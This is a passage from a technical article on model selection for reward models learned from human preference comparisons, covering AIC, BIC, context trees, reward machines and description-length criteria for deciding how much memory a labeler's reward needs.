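and the window with the highest score wins. AIC is the Akaike information criterion and BIC the Bayesian information criterion. (Most software multiplies both scores by −2 and picks the lowest, which selects the same model.) With 500 comparisons, AIC charges 1 nat per parameter and BIC charges 3.1.

### Where the charges come from

AIC corrects the fitted log-likelihood L for being computed on the same labels used to fit the model. As with the single split, errors in the fitted parameters lower the log-likelihood of new labels by p/(2N) nats per comparison, or p/2 nats over N comparisons. On the labels used for the fit, the same errors raise the log-likelihood by p/2 nats on average, because the log-likelihood is roughly quadratic near its peak and the fitted parameters maximize it. L therefore overstates how well the model would predict N new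 labels by about p nats, so AIC subtracts p from L.

The aim is prediction, and AIC does not require any of the windows to be correct. Dennis, Ponciano and colleagues (2019) explain in *Errors in Statistical Inference Under Model Misspecification* that AIC treats every candidate as an approximation and estimates which one is closest, on average, to the process behind the data. They add that the correction of one nat per parameter is accurate only for a model already fairly close to that process.

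BIC approximates the probability of the labels averaged over every reward table the window allows, weighted by each table's prior probability. Only tables within about 1/√N of the fitted values fit the labels well, so each parameter multiplies the average by a factor proportional to 1/√N, which contributes −½ ln N to its logarithm. A longer window has more parameters and therefore a larger penalty. If at least one candidate window can represent the labeler's reward, BIC is meant to select the shortest one that can.

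BIC ignores the terms that do not grow with N. Roos and Zou observe that these include a constant that can be negative and large enough to dominate the rest of the criterion at moderate sample sizes. In their experiments on Markov sources, restoring the missing terms made the selection dramatically worse, though one would expect it to help. They recommend using BIC without them.

### Counting the parameters of a window

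With a window of k steps over m events, the Bradley–Terry model is an ordinary logistic regression. Let w stand for any sequence of k + 1 events and n(w, A) for the number of times it occurs in segment A. The difference in scores is then

S(A) − S(B) = Σ r(w) · (n(w, A) − n(w, B))

where the sum runs over all m^(k+1) sequences. If the segments have equal length, adding a constant to every r(w) cancels, so one entry is not free. That leaves m^(k+1) − 1 parameters, or 2, 8, 26 and 80 for three events and windows of 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps.

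This count assumes that the data can determine every entry. If the agent can pick up the key only once per segment, the sequence K-K never occurs and the one-step window has 7 free parameters instead of 8. The safest choice for p is the rank of the matrix of count differences, which has one row per comparison and one column per sequence.

All windows must also score the same steps. A one-step window has no predecessor for the first event, so a careless implementation starts summing rewards at step 2, while the Markov reward starts at step 1. The longer-window model then no longer contains the shorter-window model as a special case, and the difference in L partly reflects which events each model could use. *RobustiPy* (2026), which describes a statistical software library, states that, in general, information criteria are comparable only between models fitted to the same response, with the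 same type of likelihood and the same sample.

There are two ways to handle opening steps that lack a full history. With ten-step segments and windows of up to three steps, every model can score steps 4 to 10 and use steps 1 to 3 only as history. The first three events then receive no reward of their own, although the labeler saw them. Alternatively, the opening steps can have their own table entries. For k = 1, this adds 2 parameters, so moving from a Markov reward adds 8 parameters instead of 6. The figures below use the first method.

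### Three events and 500 comparisons

The table shows how much a window must raise the log-likelihood above that of a Markov reward before it wins.

| Window | Free parameters | Gain needed under AIC | Gain needed under BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 2 | – | – |
| k = 1 | 8 | 6 nats | 18.6 nats |
| k = 2 | 26 | 24 nats | 74.6 nats |
| k = 3 | 80 | 78 nats | 242.4 nats |

If the labeler's reward really is Markov, any gain is overfitting, and its distribution is known. For large N, twice the gain follows a chi-squared distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared standard normal variables, with one square for each extra parameter. The six parameters of the one-step window therefore gain 3 nats on average by fitting noise. The chance that they gain more than g nats is

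e^(−g) · (1 + g + g²/2)

AIC corresponds to g = 6 and selects false memory 6.2% of the time. BIC corresponds to g = 18.6 and does so about 1.5 times in a million. Choosing the higher score on a single split into 500 and 100 comparisons selects false memory 29% of the time.

AIC's false selection rate is close to the 6% for leave-one-out cross-validation, because both methods estimate how well the model would predict a new label. As with cross-validation, more labels do not lower the rate, because, as Dennis and colleagues point out, the distribution of the AIC difference does not depend on the number of labels, N. BIC's penalty grows with N, so its false selection rate falls toward zero. For the one-step window, the rate is about 1 in 9,000 at N = 100 and 1 in 4 million at N = 1,000.

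In effect, AIC is a significance test in which the number of extra parameters, not the analyst, sets the significance level. When the extra parameters are redundant, AIC still selects the larger model 16% of the time for one parameter, 6.2% for the six of a one-step window, and 0.25% for the 24 of a two-step window. An early rule of thumb favoured the larger model only if it led by at least 2 on the usual AIC scale, which is 1 nat here. This rule lowers the one-step window's false selection rate from 6.2% to 3.0%.

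### The price in missed memory

Real memory has to meet the same threshold that produces the low rate of 1.5 in a million. The next table shows the required gain divided by N. No model can gain more than 0.693 nats per comparison over one that always predicts 50%.

| N | AIC, k = 1 | BIC, k = 1 | BIC, k = 2 | BIC, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.060 | 0.138 | 0.553 | 1.796 |
| 500 | 0.012 | 0.037 | 0.149 | 0.485 |
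| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.021 | 0.083 | 0.269 |
| 5,000 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.066 |

With 100 comparisons, neither BIC nor AIC can select a three-step window, whatever the labeler does, because both require a gain above 0.693 (AIC requires 0.78). With 500 comparisons, BIC could select it only if the Markov reward predicted badly and the longer window predicted almost perfectly.

With few labels, it is hard to show that a reward model needs even one step of memory. When a Markov reward can only predict 50% for a comparison and the labeler's true preference is 73%, adding memory raises the expected log-likelihood by 0.11 nats per comparison. For BIC to choose the one-step window half the time, such comparisons must make up essentially the whole data set at N = 100, 29% of it at N = 500 and 16% at N = 1,000. For AIC, the corresponding shares are about 32%, 6% and 3%.

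Suppose one comparison in five is of this kind. With 500 comparisons, the true gain is about 11 nats and overfitting adds about 3. AIC then detects the memory about 97% of the time, and BIC about one time in six. BIC detects it about 73% of the time with 1,000 comparisons and almost always with 2,000.

When BIC selects a Markov reward from a few hundred labels, that is very weak evidence that the labeler has no memory. The evidence for memory is much stronger if BIC selects a reward with memory, provided the assumptions behind BIC hold. Reporting the log-likelihood gain in nats beside the AIC and BIC thresholds is more informative than reporting only the selected model. For example, a gain of 14 nats from six extra parameters at N = 500 is well beyond what noise usually produces, but it is below the BIC threshold of about 18.6 nats.

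### What the theory of Markov order adds

Statisticians have long studied a simpler form of this problem, estimating the order of a Markov chain from one long sample. A chain has order k if the probability of the next symbol depends only on the last k symbols. In 1975 Tong proposed using AIC in *Determination of the order of a Markov chain by Akaike's information criterion*, and tried it on weather records, among other data. Katz worked out the large-sample behaviour in 1981. According to the summary of this result in *Markov Chain Order Estimation and χ2-divergence measure* (Baigorri, Gonçalves and Resende, 2009), AIC has a positive probability of overestimating the order no matter how long the sample. The paper also reports Katz's finding that BIC performs poorly in fairly small samples, and gives this as the main reason AIC remained more popular.

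The strongest result for BIC is in *The consistency of the BIC Markov order estimator* (Csiszár and Shields, 2000), which proves that, with probability one, BIC always gives the correct order once the sample is long enough. The proof does not need the upper limit on the order that earlier proofs assumed. The paper also shows that the Bayesian and minimum description length estimators that BIC is meant to approximate can fail, even when the symbols are independent and equally likely. In Roos and Zou's experiments, too, a rough approximation did better than the criterion it approximates.

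These theorems do not carry over directly from chains to comparisons. Each step of a chain produces a symbol that shows what followed a particular history, so the entries for different histories can be estimated separately by counting. A comparison of two ten-step segments covers twenty steps but yields only one binary answer about two sums, so one regression has to estimate all the entries together.

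A chain and a reward model also have different numbers of free parameters. The probabilities after each history must sum to one, so a chain over m symbols has m^k (m − 1) free parameters, which is 2, 6, 18 and 54 for three symbols and k = 0 to 3. Rewards have no such constraint and lose only one parameter, for the additive constant. Software written for chains therefore counts too few parameters for a reward model and penalizes it too little.

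Some of the extra reward parameters also have almost no effect on a segment's total reward. Suppose one reward gives 1 for every T and another gives 1 for every step right after a T. The second has memory and the first does not. Their totals for a segment can differ only at its two ends, because every T in the middle adds 1 under both. Two of the six parameters that the one-step window adds are of this type, so the labels provide little information about them when segments are long. Fortunately, an agent would collect almost the same total under either reward.

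The chi-squared argument does carry over, because it applies to nested regressions in general. With a fixed list of windows and enough varied segments, BIC selects the shortest correct window as N grows, while AIC still overestimates the length at a fixed rate. The list is always finite, since a window cannot reach back past the start of the segment.

For the key rule, though, no finite window is correct at every length, so BIC will select longer windows as labels accumulate, until the window is as long as the segments. The selected k then depends on the number of labels collected and is not a valid estimate of the span of the labeler's memory.

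### When the false selection rates are wrong

The rates above assume independent labels, a correct model of the labeler's noise and a large N. Preference data can violate all three assumptions, which usually leads the criteria to select too long a window.

AIC and BIC treat the 500 labels as independent. If every labeler saw each pair twice and gave the same answer both times, only 250 of them are. The duplicates double every log-likelihood, including the gain from fitting noise, but AIC's penalty stays the same. Its false selection rate for the one-step window rises from 6.2% to 42%. BIC's rises from 1.5 in a million to about 0.5%, which is still low but three thousand times higher than with independent labels. Reusing segments or relying on a small group of labelers has a similar but milder effect.

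When labels are dependent, putting a smaller N into BIC makes matters worse unless the model also accounts for the dependence. If 500 labels come from five people, replacing 500 with 5 lowers the penalty from 3.1 nats per parameter to 0.8, although the dependence calls for more caution. *Preterm Birth*, an analysis of births to the same mothers, uses the number of women as the sample size, but its models include a random effect for what siblings share. Without a similar term, the log-likelihood gain from a longer window has to be reduced. If every label appears exactly twice, the gain should be halved. If the dependence is partial, the options are to estimate how much the labels repeat one another or to return to cross-validation with related comparisons kept together.

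The second assumption concerns the link function, the formula that turns a difference in scores into a probability. Suppose a Markov labeler values every T at 2 and answers at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, but we fit the plain logistic formula. The labeler prefers one T to none 84% of the time, and three T's in a row to none 95% of the time. Under the logistic formula, these probabilities correspond to score differences of 1.68 and 2.90. A Markov reward cannot fit both because it requires the second difference to be three times the first. A one-step window can fit both by assigning 1.68 to a T that follows a different event and 0.61 to a T that follows a T.

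The labeler's apparent boredom with treasure comes entirely from the wrong formula. If the data contain equal numbers of the two comparisons, adding the false memory raises the log-likelihood by 0.013 nats per comparison. At 500 comparisons, BIC would usually reject it. By 2,000, the gain is about 27 nats against a penalty of 23, and with more data BIC will almost certainly select the false memory. Fitting the rate of random answers as an extra parameter in every model, including the Markov one, fixes this.

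Dennis and colleagues give an example of how misspecification affects ordinary hypothesis tests. The data are successes and failures with a true success rate of 65%, and the two candidate rates are 75% and 50%. Although 75% is closer to the truth, a test with 75% as the null hypothesis and a nominal error rate of 5% rejects it in favour of 50% with a probability that approaches 1 as the sample grows. Choosing by the likelihood ratio avoids this error because it converges on the closer model. In the treasure example, however, the closer model is the one with memory. BIC would correctly select the one-step window as the better predictor, but it would be a mistake to attribute its advantage to memory.

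The last assumption is that N is large compared with p. Sur, Chen and Candès (2017), in *The Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Logistic Regression Is Asymptotically a Rescaled Chi-Square*, examined what happens when it isn't. They generated 4,000 coin-flip labels, fitted a logistic regression with 1,200 irrelevant inputs, and tested each input. Tests at a nominal 5% level rejected 11% of the time, and tests at 1% rejected 3.6%. With 0.3 parameters per label, twice the log-likelihood gain from an irrelevant input is about 1.5 times what the chi-squared distribution predicts.

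An older condition for the chi-squared approximation, proved for a related class of models, requires p^(3/2) to be small compared with N. At N = 500, the ratio p^(3/2)/N is 0.05 for the one-step window, 0.27 for two steps and 1.4 for three. The 6.2% for one step is therefore believable, the 0.25% for two steps is less so, and the approximation has no support for three steps.

When the regression has more than half as many parameters as labels, it can usually fit coin flips perfectly. This makes AIC unreliable whenever the penalty for the extra parameters is smaller than the gain from a perfect fit. For example, with 140 coin-flip labels and a three-step window with 80 parameters, a perfect fit raises the log-likelihood by 97 nats over guessing, while the AIC penalty is only 78 nats larger than for a Markov reward. If the count differences behave like the random inputs in Sur and colleagues'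 analysis, AIC will almost always choose the longest window, even though the labels contain no preferences. The BIC penalty is 193 nats larger, so BIC rejects that window. Real counts repeat from segment to segment, which makes a perfect fit harder, but a fitted log-likelihood close to zero should disqualify a model whatever its AIC. If any of these assumptions is in doubt, simulating labels from a known Markov reward can show how often AIC chooses too long a window, without relying on the theoretical rate.

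### Windows that are long only where it pays

Much of the penalty on a long window is for unnecessary parameters. If only a K changes the value of what follows, a full two-step window still has separate rewards after T-T, T-O, O-T and O-O, and each adds to the penalty. Bühlmann and Wyner (1999), in *Variable Length Markov Chains*, describe the same problem for chains over the four letters of DNA. The number of parameters is 3, 12, 48, 192, 768 and 3,072 for orders 0 to 5, and it passes three million at order 10. A model with 72 parameters might be ideal, but no full chain has exactly that number.

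They let the length of the history depend on the history itself, building on an algorithm that Rissanen published in 1983. They represent this with a context tree, whose root stands for no history. The branches from the root stand for the most recent event, the branches from those for the event before it, and so on. Some branches end sooner than others. At each step, the model follows the recent events down the tree until the branch ends, and the place where it ends is the context.

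Rissanen's algorithm chooses the tree in two stages.

1. Grow the largest tree in which every final context occurs at least twice in the data.
2. For each final context, compare the predictions with and without its oldest event. If including that event gains less than a cutoff, remove it. Repeat until nothing more can go.

The gain in the second stage is exactly the difference in log-likelihood between the two trees, so each decision is a likelihood-ratio test. Bühlmann and Wyner set the cutoff at C ln n, where n is the length of the sequence, and prove that the probability of finding the correct tree approaches one, even if the true tree grows with the sample. Their proof requires C to exceed 2m + 4. With m = 3 events and n = 500, the cutoff for a single branch would be more than 62 nats, so the condition is of little practical use. Bühlmann later proposed a way to choose the constant from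 the data. Scoring every possible tree by AIC or BIC is infeasible for deep trees because there are too many.

They tested the method on fruit fly DNA. For the parts of genes that code for proteins, with the four letters merged into two classes, every branch of the selected tree had a length of 0, 3 or 6. This matches the genetic code, which is written in groups of three letters, although the algorithm had no information about that grouping. The stretches between genes needed only one letter of history. The result is encouraging because biologists already knew the right answer independently, which is rarely possible with a labeler's memory.

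A reward model has a separate reward for each of the m events in each context, and one constant cancels as before. Suppose the value of a step depends on whether a K occurred within the last k steps.

| Reach of the key | Full window | Context tree | Extra BIC charge, full window | Extra BIC charge, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 8 parameters | 5 parameters | 18.6 nats | 9.3 nats |
| 2 steps | 26 parameters | 14 parameters | 74.6 nats | 37.3 nats |
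| 3 steps | 80 parameters | 32 parameters | 242.4 nats | 93.2 nats |

The extra penalty is relative to a Markov reward at N = 500. With the tree, one step of memory needs only half as large a gain in log-likelihood to justify it, so the 14-nat gain from the earlier example is enough under BIC.

Comparisons introduce two complications. First, removing a branch from a chain affects only the counts at that branch, but removing one from a reward model changes the fit everywhere, so each pruning decision requires a new regression. Second, the search creates more chances for error. Starting from a Markov reward, the tree could single out a preceding K, a preceding T or a preceding O, each adding 3 parameters. Under AIC, each of these is selected by chance 11% of the time, so the overall false selection rate is between 11% and 33%. Under BIC, the overall rate stays below 1 in 1,000.

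The tree still uses more parameters than the key rule needs, because it branches on the most recent event first. It assigns separate rewards to a K two steps back followed by a T and a K two steps back followed by an O, even though the labeler treats these contexts alike. Each further step of history roughly doubles the number of contexts. Merging the contexts that the labeler treats alike would leave only the two states of the reward machine.

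## Choosing the number of automaton states

A reward machine's memory size is its number of states, n. Most methods for learning reward machines assume noiseless data, in which case we can choose the smallest machine that reproduces every observation. People's labels are noisy, so this rule fails, and we need a criterion for how much another state must improve the fit to justify adding it.

### The smallest consistent machine

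Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, infer a reward machine while an agent learns its task. The agent records the events it encounters and the reward after each one. When a recording contradicts the current machine, the algorithm stores that recording and builds a new machine with the fewest states needed to reproduce every stored recording.

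It can find the size by trying n = 1, then 2, and so on. For each n, it writes a logical formula that has a solution only if some machine with n states fits all the recordings. A SAT solver, a program specialised in such formulas, either finds a solution, which spells out the machine, or proves that there is none. Suppose the store holds four sequences from the key example:

| Sequence | Reward for the last step |
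|---|---|
| T | 0 |
| K-T | 1 |
| K-O-T | 1 |
| K-O-O-T | 1 |

Two states are the minimum, because with only one, T would have to give a reward of both 0 and 1. With two states, the solver returns the key machine or another machine that matches it on these sequences.

Xu and colleagues describe requiring the fewest states as a form of Occam's razor, and their proof that the agent eventually learns the best behaviour relies on this requirement. However, finding the smallest machine can be slow, because deciding whether a consistent machine with at most n states exists is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. They accept that large problems often call for faster heuristics, which may return machines with more states than necessary.

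Toro Icarte and colleagues also considered choosing the smallest machine that reproduces the rewards, but rejected this rule because such a machine may not store any information that helps the agent act, as in their cookie domain. Ideally, they would choose the machine whose best policy gets the most reward, but this would require solving the whole task for every candidate. They instead chose the machine whose state best predicts the agent's next observation. They searched for it with integer programming, constraint programming and local search, and local search worked best.

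The user sets a maximum number of states in advance. The method ranks machines by how well they fit the data and does not require a perfect fit, so a single odd observation cannot rule them all out. But the user can't choose the maximum from this ranking, because raising the maximum never worsens the best fit.

### Learning a machine from preferences

Both methods learn from recordings of single trajectories. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) uses comparisons instead. Its algorithm, REMAP, builds on L*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning an automaton by querying a teacher. REMAP gives the teacher two event sequences, and the teacher reports which ranks higher or that they rank equally. REMAP also periodically submits a complete automaton for the teacher to check. If the automaton is incorrect, the teacher returns a sequence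 that the automaton gets wrong, with the correct value.

The teacher's answers go into a table. Each row is the beginning of a sequence, each column is an ending, and each cell stands for the unknown value of the two joined together. When the teacher calls two sequences equal, their cells share one unknown value. Two beginnings lead to the same state if their rows match in every column. In the key example, with T as the ending, the teacher ranks K-T above O-T, so K and O lead to different states. K-T and K-O-T rank equally, so K and K-O can share a state. REMAP therefore adds a state only when a beginning's row differs from all the others. Once the table is complete, a constraint solver finds values for the cells that agree with all the rankings.

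Hsiung and colleagues prove that REMAP ends with the smallest correct machine. If that machine has n states and there are v possible values, REMAP asks the teacher to check at most n + v − 1 complete machines. Their machines attach the value to the state, so the key rule needs three states: no key, key in hand, and treasure just reached with the key. With two values, the teacher would check at most four machines for this rule. In tests on 14 tasks from two simulated worlds, REMAP always found the correct machine when the teacher could check machines exactly. It used about 0.21·s·ln s comparisons for s distinct sequences, or roughly 1,500 for 1,000 sequences.

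Because a person can't check a whole automaton, the teacher can test it on random sequences instead. To keep the error rate below 5% with 95% confidence, the paper's formula requires at least 74 sequences for the first proposed automaton and 116 for the fourth. The probability of recovering the exact automaton approached one as the number of test sequences grew. The teacher still has to know the correct value of each sequence, which most labelers can't supply.

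REMAP also assumes a teacher who ranks sequences by their final value, whereas a Bradley–Terry labeler responds to the total. REMAP's teacher therefore ranks K-T-O and O-O-O equally, since both end on 0, although their total rewards are 1 and 0. The teacher must also be able to report ties. If it always had to pick a winner, no cells would merge, and the table would soon require more distinct values than exist.

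Above all, the teacher must be consistent. Hsiung and colleagues leave inconsistent answers to future work.

### What one wrong label does

Inconsistent labels can make the fitting problem unsolvable. If a labeler prefers one segment 73% of the time and judges the same pair twice independently, the two answers disagree 39% of the time. When they disagree, no automaton of any size satisfies both, so a search that raises n until every comparison fits will never stop.

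An error on a sequence that appears only once has effects that are harder to notice. Suppose the last step of K-O-O-T in the table above is recorded as 0 when it should be 1. Two states are then too few. T has reward 0 in the start state, so it can have reward 1 only in the other state, and K must lead there. The T in K-O-T also has reward 1, so an O must leave the machine in that state. A second O would leave it there too, which would give the T in K-O-O-T a reward of 1 instead of the recorded 0. The solver therefore adds a third state, and the new machine has a rule that the labeler does not, which is that the key expires after two O's.

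The smallest machine consistent with every label tends to grow with the number of labels, even when the labeler has no memory. This is because larger datasets usually contain more errors, and the machine can fit them by adding states. With an error rate of 5%, the chance that 100 labels contain no error is 0.6%. A machine with one state for every possible history can assign any reward to the last step of any sequence. This takes 13 states for three-step segments and 29,524 for ten-step segments.

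### Letting the machine leave some data unexplained

The obvious remedy is to allow exceptions but penalize them. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called PROB-IRM. The labels describe events in a trajectory, and they are noisy because the sensors are imperfect. Whether the trajectory reached the goal is always known. The problem therefore differs from that of noisy preferences, but it raises the same question of how many states to allow.

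For each recorded trajectory, the sensors give a probability for every event at every step. PROB-IRM draws plausible event sequences from these probabilities and gives each distinct sequence a weight, which is larger if the sequence came up often. A logic-based learning program then looks for the machine with the lowest total of

length of the machine's rules + weight of the sequences it gets wrong

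Leaving a rare sequence unexplained incurs a smaller penalty than adding several rules to explain it. Parać and colleagues tested the method on three errands in a simulated office, such as fetching coffee and taking it to a desk. Agents with learned machines usually did about as well as those with handcrafted ones, except at the highest noise levels on the two harder tasks. With three noisy sensors, the method was reliable down to about 75% confidence in a detected event, but at 50%, training did not finish within 24 hours.

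The 2026 extension, *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues), explains why its method does not raise n one state at a time. Earlier methods do this and stop at the first n that covers every example. With soft constraints, the program can ignore examples for a penalty, so it can always find an acceptable machine at a small n. The search then stops too early and treats real structure as noise. Hard constraints cause the opposite error, adding states to fit noise. Parac and colleagues therefore allow up to 10 states from the start and choose how many the machine uses by total score, which means the machine is no longer guaranteed to be the smallest possible.

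The new version matched handcrafted machines on most tasks, including three in which the agent had to touch moving coloured balls in a given order. A method that assumed perfect sensors did well on most of these tasks without noise, but much worse with it. With 80% sensor confidence, agents using the new version did well on sequences of up to three locations, got worse at four and mostly failed at five, because recordings without an error became too rare for it to learn the rule.

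Agent performance can be a misleading guide to the number of states, because a less accurate machine can lead to better performance than the correct one. When all the sensors for the coffee task were noisy, agents with learned machines did better than agents with the handcrafted machine that described the task correctly. False detections sometimes caused the correct machine to end an episode too soon, while the learned machine was slower to mark the task as complete.

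### The missing exchange rate

The method still requires choosing how much exceptions count relative to rules. Parac and colleagues scale the weights of all examples to a fixed total and tune that total by experiment. A transition adds 2 to the length and each condition on it adds 1, so a transition with two conditions adds 4. With their usual total of 3,200, such a transition offsets its added length if it explains 0.125% of the weight. With a total of 100, it must explain 4%, and machines learned with totals of 100 or 200 did not solve the task reliably.

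When the total weight of the recordings is fixed, more data can't justify a larger machine. Parac and colleagues give an example in which the agent succeeds by reaching either A or B, the total weight is 10, and each transition adds a penalty of 6. If half the recordings end at A and half at B, a machine that recognises only A is penalised 6 for its one transition and 5 for the recordings that end at B, for a total of 11. The correct machine has two transitions and a penalty of 12, so the method chooses the incorrect machine however many recordings there are. If the proportions shift back and forth, the method can alternate between an A machine and a B machine forever, although Parac and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice because the number of recordings needed for each switch grows exponentially.

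When we fit an automaton to preference labels, we want the total penalty for misfit to grow with every label. The negative log-likelihood does this because it adds a term for each one. If we also measure the automaton's size in the same units, such as bits, we don't have to tune a weight between fit and size.

### A two-part code for automata

Description length uses bits for both. Imagine sending the labels to someone who already has the segments. We could first send a machine, and then send the labels using a code based on the machine's predictions. A label to which the machine gives probability P takes −log₂ P bits, so good predictions make the second part shorter. We choose the machine that gives the shortest total message:

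n·m·log₂ n − log₂((n − 1)!) + (f/2)·log₂ N − Σᵢ log₂ P(label i)

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the transitions. With n states and m events, the machine has n·m transitions, and naming the next state takes log₂ n bits for each. The second term is subtracted because the names of the states are arbitrary except for the initial one, so (n − 1)! transition tables describe the same machine.

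The third term adds ½ log₂ N bits for each of the f free reward values, because the labels can't determine any further digits. This is the BIC penalty in different units. There are nm reward values and one constant cancels, so f = nm − 1. The final term is the negative log-likelihood in bits.

With three events and 500 comparisons, the costs relative to a single state are:

| States | Transitions | Additional reward values | Total | Per comparison |
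|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 bits | 13.4 bits | 19.4 bits | 0.039 bits |
| 3 | 13.3 bits | 26.9 bits | 40.2 bits | 0.080 bits |
| 4 | 21.4 bits | 40.3 bits | 61.8 bits | 0.124 bits |

When a comparison depends on the key, predicting the labeler's 73% preference instead of guessing saves the usual 0.11 nats, or 0.16 bits. The second state therefore saves as many bits as it adds once about 120 of the 500 comparisons, or 24%, depend on the key. Slightly fewer are enough in practice, because the second state also saves about 2 bits by fitting noise.

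To compare this with windows and context trees, suppose the key affects the treasure only if the agent picked it up within the last few steps. The machine then needs one state for each step since the key, plus one for no recent key. The charges at N = 500, converted to nats, are:

| The key counts if it came within | Full window (BIC) | Context tree (BIC) | Reward machine (two-part code) |
|---|---|---|---|
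| 1 step | 18.6 nats | 9.3 nats | 13.5 nats |
| 2 steps | 74.6 nats | 37.3 nats | 27.8 nats |
| 3 steps | 242.4 nats | 93.2 nats | 42.8 nats |
| Any number of steps | – | – | 13.5 nats |

The tree has a smaller BIC penalty at one step, partly because the penalty omits the bits needed to describe the tree. From two steps on, the machine has the smaller penalty, and it represents the original key rule with two states.

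Memory is easier to detect when it has a smaller complexity penalty. In the earlier example, where one comparison in five depended on memory, BIC selected the one-step window about one time in six with 500 comparisons and 73% of the time with 1,000. If the same gain comes from a two-state machine, the two-part code selects it about 40% of the time with 500 comparisons and over 90% with 1,000. These figures assume that the search includes the correct transitions.

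This result depends on the code, however. The key machine has only two distinct rewards, 0 and 1, but the formula counts five free values. Another code could send one number for the gap between a low and a high reward, plus one bit per transition to mark its reward as low or high. A Markov reward would need three such bits and a two-state machine six. The second state would then add 6 + 3 = 9 bits instead of 19.4, and 56 comparisons could be enough to justify it.

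Either code is legitimate if the analyst chooses it before seeing the labels. Someone who tries several codes and reports the one that favours memory is fitting the code to the data, so the safest practice is to choose the code before fitting the reward model.

### Code length for agents, and probabilities over machines

Marcus Hutter used a similar criterion in *Feature Reinforcement Learning* (2009) to choose what an agent should remember. His method, ΦMDP, searches for a map Φ from the agent's entire history to a state. It minimizes the number of bits needed to encode the sequence of states given the actions, plus the number needed to encode the rewards given the states and actions. Both codes include half the logarithm of the data size for every estimated probability. The rewards take more bits to encode when the map has too few states, and the state sequence takes more when it has too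 many.

A preference model does not need the term for encoding the state sequence. An agent has to predict the next state in order to plan, but a reward model is given the events of a completed segment and can compute the states from them. Dropping that term and encoding the labels instead of the rewards gives something close to the two-part code, except for the bits that describe the machine itself.

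Code lengths can also be converted into probabilities. If a machine that takes b bits to describe is given a prior probability proportional to 2^(−b), the machine with the shortest total message is the most probable given the labels. This helps when the totals are close. In the example with 500 comparisons, one in five of which depend on the key, the second state saves about 18.2 bits on average but takes 19.4 bits to describe. The one-state machine therefore has the shorter total message, but its advantage of 1.3 bits (before rounding) gives odds of only about 2.4 to 1.

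In 2024, Topper, Velasquez and Atia extended Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, to reward machines. They searched for a good machine with simulated annealing, which makes random changes and accepts fewer of those that make the machine worse as the search continues. According to Hsiung and colleagues, the user has to supply the number of states, n, and tune the method's settings by experiment. A prior over machines of one size does not help to choose between sizes. That choice would require a prior that covers every n and the probability of the labels under each n, averaged over all machines of that size. A search for the single best machine doesn't provide this average.

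### Why the usual derivation of BIC fails

The derivation of BIC does not hold for this comparison, although counting each machine's parameters and applying BIC would be simpler. The derivation assumes that the labels determine every parameter, so that the log-likelihood has a single peak and falls in every direction from it. This assumption fails when one state is enough, which is the case we need to test. The second state can then assign the same rewards as the first, so that the transitions between them have no effect on any score, or no event leads to the second state, so that its rewards have no effect. Very different machines therefore fit equally well, and the log-likelihood has no single peak.

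The chi-squared law from the previous section fails for the same reason. If we fixed the transitions before seeing the labels, the law would hold with three degrees of freedom, one for each reward value that a false second state adds. But the fit also chooses the transitions. Two states and three events allow 2⁶ = 64 transition tables, and in 56 of them the second state is reachable. Each of these 56 divides the histories differently and can fit noise in a different way, and the fit selects the one with the largest gain.

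The table shows how often a Markov labeler would appear to need a second state at N = 500. Each upper limit is the sum of the chances for all 56 tables. The true rates are lower because many tables divide the segments in similar ways.

| Charge for the second state | Transitions fixed in advance | Best of 56 tables |
|---|---|---|
| AIC on reward values, 3 nats | 11% | above 11%, no useful upper limit |
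| BIC on reward values, 9.3 nats | 0.03% | at most 1.8% |
| Two-part code, 13.5 nats | 0.0006% | at most 0.03% |

Of the three criteria, only the two-part code penalizes the search over transition tables. Its 6 bits for the transitions equal 4.2 nats (ln 64), which roughly offsets the advantage of trying 64 tables. The number of tables rises to 19,683 for three states and 16.8 million for four, so a criterion that counts only reward values becomes more lenient as states are added.

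If the transitions are probabilities that the fit can adjust smoothly, counting them as ordinary parameters instead makes the penalty too large. In a simplified case, a is the probability that a K moves the machine to the second state, b is the extra reward for a T there, and the labels depend only on the product ab. BIC still counts two parameters, which gives a penalty of ln N, or 6.2 nats at N = 500.

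If the second state is false, the product is zero, and every point with a = 0 or b = 0 fits perfectly. These points form two crossing lines. Averaging the likelihood over all values of a and b gives a charge of

½ ln N − ln ln N

plus a constant. This comes to 1.3 nats at N = 500. If the second state is real, the good fits lie on a smooth curve, the ln ln N term disappears, and the charge is 3.1 nats. The correct charge therefore depends on whether the second state exists, which is what we wanted to find out.

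Sumio Watanabe proposed a way around this in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2013). WBIC, as the criterion is known, needs no parameter count:

1. Raise the likelihood to the power 1/ln N, which is 0.16 at N = 500, and multiply it by the prior. This gives a much flatter distribution over the parameters than the usual posterior.
2. Draw many sets of parameters from this distribution.
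3. Average the log-likelihood L over the draws. This average is the score, and the highest score wins.

In an ordinary model with p parameters, the scatter of the draws around the peak lowers the average log-likelihood by about (p/2)·ln N, so WBIC agrees with BIC. When some directions are flat, the draws can spread along them without worsening the fit, and the penalty shrinks by the right amount to leading order.

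Sampling is difficult because the draws must cover all the regions that fit well, and samplers often get stuck in one of them. Watanabe's theory also assumes parameters that vary smoothly, but the transitions of an ordinary reward machine are discrete. For two or three states, it is easier to try every transition table. With the transitions fixed, the score is a sum of reward values, and fitting these is an ordinary logistic regression for which BIC is usually valid. We can then average over the tables, weighting each by its prior probability. For two states this takes at most 64 quick regressions. Larger machines need a search, and if it misses the best machine, memory will look less useful than it is.

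### Extra states in hidden Markov models

Statisticians have more experience with hidden Markov models, where an unobserved state changes at random and influences each observation. Ecologists use them to infer behaviour such as resting or foraging from an animal's movements, and must also choose how many states to include. Simulations in *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models* (Pohle, Langrock and colleagues, 2017) showed that standard criteria tend to give more states than anyone can interpret. Real data contain structure that the model leaves out, and extra states absorb it.

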